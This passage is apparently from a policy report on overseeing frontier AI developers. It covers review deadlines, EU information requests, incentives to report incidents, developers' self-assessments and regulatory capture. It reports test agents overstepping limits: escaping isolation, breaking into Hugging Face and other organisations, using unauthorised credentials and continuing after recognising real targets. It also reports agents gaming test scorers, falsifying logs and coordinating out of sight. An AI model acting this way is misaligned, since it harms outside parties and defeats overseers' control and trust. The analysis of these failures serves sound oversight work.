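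The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30 days. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March and the agency uses the extension, which gives it until 30 April. If the agency recommends a better filter on 20 April, the developer would generally have to install it before releasing the model. If the agency hasn't finished its review by the deadline, the developer may release the model.

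This gives a developer a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly. A company that took three weeks to produce its test logs would use up a third of the maximum period. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed regulations, could try to prevent this by pausing the period whenever the agency is waiting for documents. The bill has gone to two House committees and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it.

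Both schemes would come too late for the break-ins that happened during testing, because they concern access before a developer shares or releases a model. By the time a developer has a finished model to submit, its agents may have been running inside the company for months.

### Access and talks in Europe

The European Commission also had to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation for most of 2026. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that from August developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models, Agence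 Europe reported.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. In these meetings, a developer explains how it assesses and reduces risks, and officials tell it what they expect. The office reserves its formal powers for when the meetings are not enough. Starting with meetings makes sense for officials with a small staff, because an engineer can often explain in an hour what would take weeks to settle by letter. But a company can choose what to disclose in an informal meeting, so officials who rely on these meetings may not learn what it left out.

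Companies also gain from joining informal talks with the Commission. When the Commission first used its new powers, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that not every provider would receive a request, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks.

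### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026. Published dates range from 24 to 29 August, but 29 August is too late, because Virkkunen had told Euractiv by 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), also from 26 August, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had been sent requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August as the exact day. The 1 September announcement in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) publicly confirmed requests that had already been sent.

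The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by humans or by an AI system;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Other questions concerned copyright and training data. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

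Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but Euractiv explains that if a developer does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. An incorrect or misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, states that the AI Office sent its requests because it judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

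In November, after the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions on the 6th, Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. She said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

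Her account points to a weakness in reporting incidents one at a time. Ten separate reports may each describe a faulty test environment that the developer has since repaired. Officials would need the total number of incidents and the number of agents running to tell whether the problem was getting worse. They would also need to know how the developer searched for incidents, because a rise from two to ten could mean that its agents had become more dangerous or that its monitoring had improved.

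Answering the second set of questions is a duty, but it is no longer proactive, because the Commission had to know that something was missing before it could ask. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts had raised the same concern in October, warning that many incidents may go unreported.

### Does the AI Act reach testing?

The Commission's legal position is weaker than its questions suggest. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.

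A Commission official interpreted the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing, but that it would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison helps explain why the Commission wants the power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. The exemption depends on what the developer was doing, and an escape does not clearly turn a test into a release. The same article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials that gather data outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that description.

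The Commission has a stronger argument when a model is already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Europeans can buy one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption covers only testing "prior to" a release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market when the agents attacked, OpenAI would struggle to rely on the exemption for that model. But the agents also used a second model, and if OpenAI had not released it, the exemption might still cover that model's part in the attack. A regulator would then have to work out which model did what, using logs that only the developer holds.

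OpenAI and Anthropic reported anyway, so the dispute made little difference to those first notices. But if Scannell is right, a developer that preferred to stay silent could choose not to report an escape during pre-release testing without breaking the Act's reporting duty.

### When silence is cheaper

A company that is legally obliged to report may still find it cheaper not to. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) models this choice for people or firms who can report their own harmful acts. A company that stays silent pays a penalty only if the authorities find out, while one that reports is certain to pay whatever penalty the law sets for self-reporting.

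Suppose a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being found out and fined $1 million. Its expected fine is $100,000. If a company that reports must pay the full $1 million, silence saves it $900,000 on average. If the law cuts the fine to $50,000 for companies that report, reporting saves $50,000 on average.

Kaplow and Shavell showed that such a discount need not weaken deterrence. Before the discount, a company deciding whether to take a risk faced an expected fine of $100,000. If those who report pay just under $100,000, the company faces almost the same expected fine, but the authorities learn of the incident without spending money to find it. The company also swaps a small chance of a large fine for a certain small one, which helps anyone who dislikes risk. Complete forgiveness also encourages reporting, but it removes the fine as a reason to prevent the incident.

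Other costs can matter more than the fine. When an incident becomes known, a developer may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to postpone a release. Let *p* be the chance of discovery, *F* the fine after silence, *R* the fine after a report, and *C* these other costs. A company that cares only about expected cost will report if:

*R* + *C* < *p* × (*F* + *C*)

The amounts in this table are illustrative.

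| Chance of discovery | Fine after silence | Fine after a report | Other costs once known | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $1 million | None | $100,000 | $1 million | Silence |
| 10% | $1 million | $50,000 | None | $100,000 | $50,000 | Report |
| 60% | $1 million | $500,000 | None | $600,000 | $500,000 | Report |
| 10% | $10 million | $500,000 | None | $1 million | $500,000 | Report |
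| 10% | $1 million | None | $5 million | $600,000 | $5 million | Silence |
| 10% | $50 million | None | $5 million | $5.5 million | $5 million | Report |

With $5 million of other costs, even forgiving the entire fine is not enough at the original level. The state would have to raise the chance of discovery above 83% or the fine above $45 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for each violation after the first. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, which could be many times $45 million for a leading developer. The EU can therefore change this calculation through fines alone, while California and New York would need other means.

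Confidentiality is one of them. If a confidential report became public only one time in twenty, the expected cost would fall from $5 million to $250,000, less than the $600,000 cost of staying silent. This is a good reason for California to keep incident reports out of public records, but customers and possible victims may then hear nothing.

An incident may also do more damage if the company is caught concealing it than if it reports it. If a discovered cover-up would cost the company $20 million instead of $5 million, the expected cost of silence at a 10% chance of discovery is $2.1 million, still less than the cost of reporting. At a 25% chance it is $5.25 million, and the company does better to report.

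Officials are much more likely to discover some incidents than others. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may notice. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, and its co-founder suspected a frontier laboratory before OpenAI confirmed it. But if a model tampers with research inside its own developer, officials may depend on a whistleblower to find out. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to report attacks on outsiders, which officials might have heard about anyway. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has tried to improve its chances of discovering incidents by opening channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on others' models.

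California's SB 53 differs from the simple model in that it penalizes a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, but not separately for the incident itself. A report could still expose the developer to a penalty by revealing that it had broken its own framework, and SB 53 does not expressly reduce penalties for developers that come forward. A legislature could reduce the penalty for the framework breach in such cases and keep the full penalty for concealment.

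The calculation also assumes that the company knows about the incident. A developer that monitors its agents carefully will find more to report than one that hardly looks, so it will bear more of the burden of reporting. Higher fines for concealment could therefore make some companies less eager to look for incidents. To prevent this, a law would have to require monitoring and penalize companies that neglect it, even if no one finds an incident.

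## How far can developers' own assessments be trusted?

A developer can report only what it has noticed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered after the fact that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Self-assessment can also produce results that a company does not want. That year, OpenAI restricted one model and held back another because of its own tests. In each case, outsiders could check only part of the evidence.

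### What OpenAI reported before the attack

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026, two days before its agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The card rates the largest version, Sol, "High" for cyber risk but below "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In the main test for that level, Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used software. It found credible ones but never produced a complete working attack.

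Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Irregular, a security company, judged Sol equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and still limited against hardened targets. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a larger improvement, with Sol completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but noted that real networks are larger and more complex than simulated ones.

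OpenAI also tested how Sol behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. It replayed parts of its staff's coding work with the new model, and an automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI wrote that the absolute rates "remain low". In one published example, Sol searched for hidden credentials and used them in a way the user had not authorised.

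OpenAI had disclosed the right kind of problem, but a low rate is not very reassuring when the company runs so many agents. If one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a company that starts 30,000 runs should expect 30 such cases. The estimate also assumes that each agent acts alone. In July the agents found each other, and hundreds could quickly use what one had discovered.

The card did not cover the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. The attack therefore exposes a gap in what OpenAI published, but it doesn't prove that the company rated Sol wrongly. A careful assessment of a product can leave out a more dangerous system at the same company. California keeps internal-use summaries confidential,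 so the public cannot compare any such assessment of the research model with what the model later did.

### What the investigations found

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were taking cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. The agents bypassed both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI.

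The company had several chances to notice earlier:

- **12 May:** during training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** an internal team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board. On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue.
- **5 July:** after an outage, the security team opens an incident and repairs the affected system. The evaluations then restart.
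- **11–13 July:** the attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has affected OpenAI's data.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) is the main source for the dates from 16 July. The message of 17 July is the most telling, because it suggests that OpenAI did not know about its own role in the attack. If a regulator had asked its managers a week earlier whether the test agents were under control, they might have answered yes in good faith.

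Some employees had seen warning signs in May, but OpenAI found that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A regulator that relies on company reports hears from the managers who sign them, and those managers may know less than some of their researchers.

OpenAI also found a cause in its own training. In some runs, agents had received rewards after cheating, for example by obtaining the program they were supposed to recreate and copying it. That may have taught the research model to look for similar shortcuts in its tests. According to CyberScoop's report on the findings, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. This was a damaging admission, since better security alone would not fix such a problem.

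#### The outside inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Many press accounts had assumed they were trying to steal the answers.

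Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating, but the first set of evidence was incomplete, and less persistent outsiders might have drawn their conclusions from it.

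The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained passages that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the team saw were small, and Greenblatt reports no successful change to the original records. Still, these agents were trying to alter their logs, and a law that requires developers to keep logs depends on those logs being accurate.

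OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which did not examine the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also says that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

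Some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims have not been independently checked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* asserts that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. That may well be true, but it depends on a test that OpenAI ran itself and that the outside team had no mandate to repeat. METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

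### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The company started the review on 23 July and within a day had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

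Hugging Face had detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected theirs. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. Without the review, these break-ins might never have been discovered.

The review also shows that a spot check would probably miss such rare events. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Finding them requires searching the whole archive with tools designed to detect roughly the right kind of event, and the developer is in the best position to do that. But the result depends on the search. Anthropic searched cybersecurity tests, so its figure does not show how often such events occur when its staff use models for ordinary work.

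Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to an operational failure. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Attacking a real company while believing the company is part of the exercise is a different kind of mistake from knowingly escaping.

The company's own evidence does not fully fit this explanation. In one incident, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in all four runs that the target was real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. Mythos 5 initially reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. Only the third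 model, an internal research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic published all these details, including those that weaken its preferred explanation. But it still chose which explanation to put forward, and a less open company could have given the same explanation without mentioning what Opus 4.7 had recognised. METR was discussing an independent review with access to every transcript.

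### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its public assurances as well as its conduct. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

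California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which under state law includes misleading the public. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI itself told Attorney General Bonta's office of more than 80 times it had lost control of agents during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

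OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working constructively with Attorney General Bonta (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, so nobody outside the company knows the full extent of the problem.

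The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for either. The state's other requests matter far more. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

A trial could compare what OpenAI told the public with what its employees knew at the time, which neither outside inquiry did. The state would presumably ask for internal messages from May and June. But a court can make that comparison only years after the event, and so far the best-known number in the case, the 80 losses of control, comes from a company's report about its own models.

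### The Astra decisions

The best evidence in favour of self-assessment also comes from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical for cyber risk. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the first time it had rated any model Critical. It paused some internal work, and only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Axios reported that the release was delayed. Later that month, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

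OpenAI's tests had consequences. The company did not rate Astra "High" or sell 6.1, and a developer that always skewed its results in favour of release would have done both.

This evidence is limited. Both decisions followed a public scandal, when several state attorneys general were already asking questions, so they only show how OpenAI behaves under public scrutiny. Customers also learn from a "Critical" rating that a product is exceptionally powerful, and OpenAI began supplying Astra to selected customers two days after it confirmed the rating. The decision to hold back 6.1 is stronger evidence, because a company gains much less from announcing that a model cannot follow limits. But that news came through a newspaper, without test results, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the model did or whether other considerations played a part.

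There is some independent evidence about Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of the UK institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measured the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities, so they support the rating only indirectly.

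| What the company concluded | What outsiders could check | What rested on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol was below "Critical" | The UK institute and Irregular tested Sol themselves | OpenAI's main test for the Critical level, and its summary of the outside results |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat on a test | Hugging Face had its own records; METR and Redwood read transcripts from the week of the attack | Most earlier and later events, the quality of the safeguards, and whether the repairs work |
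| Claude models broke into three organisations | The organisations could examine their systems once Anthropic had told them | How well Anthropic searched, and whether it missed other cases |
| GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" | The UK institute tested a pre-release version | The tests that led OpenAI to the rating |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was not fit for release | Only that OpenAI did not release it | The test results and the reasons for the decision |

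Outsiders have good reason to believe a developer that reports bad news about its own model, because the company usually loses by reporting it and a single demonstration can confirm it. Good news suits the company better and is harder to confirm, as in the example of the 30 failed break-ins. A regulator with time to check only a few claims should therefore check the reassuring ones.

### Scores for frameworks, reports and promises

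Several groups score developers on their published documents, which at least lets readers compare companies. The scores from the second half of 2025 are low.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries to the frameworks of twelve companies. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 52%. Companies did particularly badly at stating in numbers how much risk they would accept and at looking for risks that nobody had listed.

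*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led project, checked whether developers disclosed 100 items about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers much besides safety, and a company can disclose a great deal about a poorly tested model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that sixteen companies had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the commitment to secure model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The method gives no credit for anything a company keeps private, so some of those eleven may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

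In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, eight experts graded eight companies on overall safety, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+; Google DeepMind a C; xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D; and Alibaba a D−. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and a different panel might have given higher grades, so the order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades themselves.

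OpenAI scored comparatively well on kept promises and overall safety, but within a year its test agents had broken into another company. One case cannot discredit a scoring method, but this one is consistent with the limits of scoring companies from public documents. Such documents can show whether a company promises to monitor its agents, but assessing whether the on-call engineer will stop a test when an alert arrives requires access to the company.

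These scores are still useful to a regulator. An official with no inside access and little technical skill can see from a framework's text that it contains no figure for acceptable risk. But the regulator should give a good score less weight than a bad one.

### Anthropic changes its own policy

A company can also rewrite the document that a score describes. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, the company had promised to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

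Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most capable models or influence other developers. It also argued that the science was less clear than it had hoped. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made a promise tied to that threshold hard to apply. It added that governments had moved more slowly than it expected, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, especially those against theft by states.

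These are serious arguments, and the one about thresholds matches the Oxford review led by Ziosi, which found that test results are only weakly linked to harm. But every developer can use the argument about competition, even the leader, which can point to how quickly the others are catching up. If they all use it, no developer will pause. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

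In exchange, Anthropic promises in the new policy to disclose more, through regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, the company admitted to gaps in its security against insiders. Outsiders may now learn more about the risks. But it was fairly easy to check whether the company had paused when its safeguards weren't ready, and it would be much harder to show that it had misjudged its lead.

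Anthropic announced the revision, gave reasons for it and accepted criticism, without making any false statement or hiding any result. Lawful changes like this, and like the earlier example of the biological threshold raised from 25% to 50%, may be a more common problem for regulators than falsified assessments.

A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first signs of a break-in, and it could have described this as temporary maintenance. Its conduct that week was better evidence of its attitude than the wording of either version.

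### German banks and American factories

One year of incidents at two companies is a small sample. Other industries have had to assess themselves for decades, and two well-known studies of the practice had opposite results.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks have to hold capital against loans that may fail. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed.

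Banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed rules. The researchers used loan records from Germany's central bank to compare the two within a single bank. In the 2016 version of the paper, the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. A bank that predicted ten defaults in 1,000 loans would see 15 to 20.

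Two findings suggest that this gap was not an honest modelling error. The understatement was larger at banks that gained more from it. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models, although they reported those loans as safer. Their lending staff apparently knew about the risk that was missing from the regulatory estimates.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) is more encouraging. In the 1990s, fourteen American states had laws that required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and to plan reductions. The laws set no limit on pollution, and factories generally did not have to carry out the plans. Bennear compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, about 31,000 in all, before and after the laws took effect. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others. The effect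 faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had already found the easy reductions when they made their first plans.

Factories reported their own release figures to a federal inventory, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting rather than lower releases. Factories in every state had the same reporting duty, which makes this less likely, but a planning law might still have changed how carefully a factory measured its waste.

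#### Why the results differ

The banks' estimates went directly into a formula, so reporting less risk saved them money. A factory gained nothing by understating its pollution in its plan, because no charge or limit depended on what it wrote. It could gain from an accurate plan, because toxic waste is often material that the factory bought and must then pay to dispose of. A manager who had never added up the cost might find that using less was cheaper.

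| | German banks | American factories | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of reporting a high risk** | More capital, at once | None from the plan itself | Often a delayed release or expensive safeguards |
| **Benefit to the firm of finding the problem** | Small, if the bank already knew | Often lower costs for materials and disposal | Large for faults that annoy customers, small for risks that fall on strangers |
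| **How others can compare the claim with the outcome** | Loans default within a few years | Yearly figures for each factory, reported by the factories | Break-ins and failed safeguards sometimes come to light; catastrophes are too rare to count |

Frontier developers resemble both, depending on the question they are asked. A developer wants to know whether its coding agent deletes users' files or invents research results, because customers will not pay for one that does. A duty to look for such faults and plan for them could work as it did for the factories. OpenAI's published examples of Sol's misbehaviour are mostly of this kind, and the company described them in detail.

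A developer assessing whether its model crosses a dangerous threshold is in a position closer to that of the banks, because one result lets it release the model and another means months of delay while competitors advance. The developer also has more room for judgement. It can choose the test, the elicitation and the wording of the threshold, whereas the banks had to fit their risk models to records of past defaults and get them approved. After a few years, somebody could also check the banks' estimates by counting the failed loans, but nobody can wait for a series of epidemics to check whether biological assessments were too optimistic.

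The comparison with banking has limits. No AI law yet uses a formula to turn a developer's risk estimate into a charge, as banking rules do, so the incentive to understate risk is less exact. A bank that was slightly too optimistic also had little to fear from any single loan, whereas a developer whose model caused a disaster could be ruined. That should encourage honesty about the largest risks, at least among managers who expect to bear the consequences. In the Astra rating, a developer reported a high risk even though doing so was against its own interests, which one would not expect from the banking study.

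Legislators can influence how honestly developers assess their own models. If a finding of high risk automatically blocks a release, the developer has a strong reason to find low risk, so outsiders must be able to repeat the test. If the finding only obliges the developer to plan and disclose, the developer can be more honest, but the law does less to stop a dangerous model. The pollution laws worked without setting limits partly because planning saved the factories money, whereas a developer saves nothing by delaying a model that endangers other people.

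The German study also suggests a way to detect understatement. The researchers found it by comparing what banks told their supervisors with the interest rates they charged, which reflected what the banks believed. A developer's reports can likewise be compared with its conduct. An official with access to internal records could ask why a developer reports that a model poses little cyber risk but forbids most of its own staff to run it without supervision, or why its security team asks for stronger isolation than the filing describes.

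## How could regulators that depend on developers be captured?

A regulator will catch a developer understating a risk only if its officials are willing to look. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts from serving the public interest to serving the regulated firms, and it does not require a bribe. Officials may go easy on a developer because they need its data, hope to work there, or have come to see the risks as its engineers do, and still believe they are doing their job.

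*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, firms know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, which is a good reason to look for capture but does not show that it has happened.

### Industries that get the rules they want

The best-known account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. An industry could ask the state for money, but a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. Established firms therefore often prefer the state to keep competitors out, hold back rival products or fix prices.

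In one of Stigler's examples, from the early 1930s, American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited how heavy a truck could be. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states. They were looser where roads were better, which a legislature concerned only about its highways might also have chosen. But they were also looser where the average rail journey was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, which damage to roads does not explain.

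Voters tolerate rules that favour a few firms because each voter loses too little to organise against them, while the firms gain a great deal. Because the United States has only about five frontier developers, they can organise far more easily than the people who would bear the risk.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler was writing when single-industry regulators controlled who could fly an airliner or run a trucking line. Companies more often want less safety regulation than more. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call pressure to weaken or remove rules "corrosive capture" and believe it is now probably much more common than pressure to expand them.

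### The price of an honest report

Stigler explained why an industry would want to influence its regulator. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, journal article 1991) examined what a legislature can do about that influence when only the regulator understands the firm.

In the model, a firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. A low-cost firm can therefore pretend to have high costs and collect more money than it needs. An agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs, which it can either give to Congress or hide by claiming to have found nothing. It can't invent evidence, so all it can sell to the firm is an agreement to hide the proof.

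The firm can reward the agency's silence with favours such as a future job, friendly relations, an absence of public criticism, or donations to politicians who influence the agency. Favours are an inefficient reward because they carry legal risks and an official may value an expensive dinner at much less than it cost. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm must spend 1 + *λ* dollars to give the agency something worth one dollar.

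Let *G* be the firm's gain from silence, and let *s* be the extra reward that the agency receives from Congress for disclosing what it found. To buy silence, the firm has to make up for that lost reward, which costs it (1 + *λ*) × *s*. Congress can rely on the agency if this is at least as much as the firm would gain:

(1 + *λ*) × *s* ≥ *G*

Suppose a regulator finds that a new model crosses a dangerous threshold, and disclosing this would cost the developer $100 million in delayed sales. Favours worth $1 to the regulator cost the developer $2, so 1 + *λ* = 2. To prevent capture, the regulator must gain at least $50 million from disclosure. If it would gain only $40 million, the developer could match that with favours costing $80 million and still be $20 million better off.

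No agency can pay such rewards. Fifty million dollars is more than three times CAISI's funding for this year, and CAISI would have to offer it for every serious finding. The stakes for a leading developer could also be much higher than $100 million. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency has either firm proof or nothing, but testers of AI models often have to interpret ambiguous results. Even if the money existed, a $50 million reward for finding a danger would give them a strong reason to interpret those results as dangerous.

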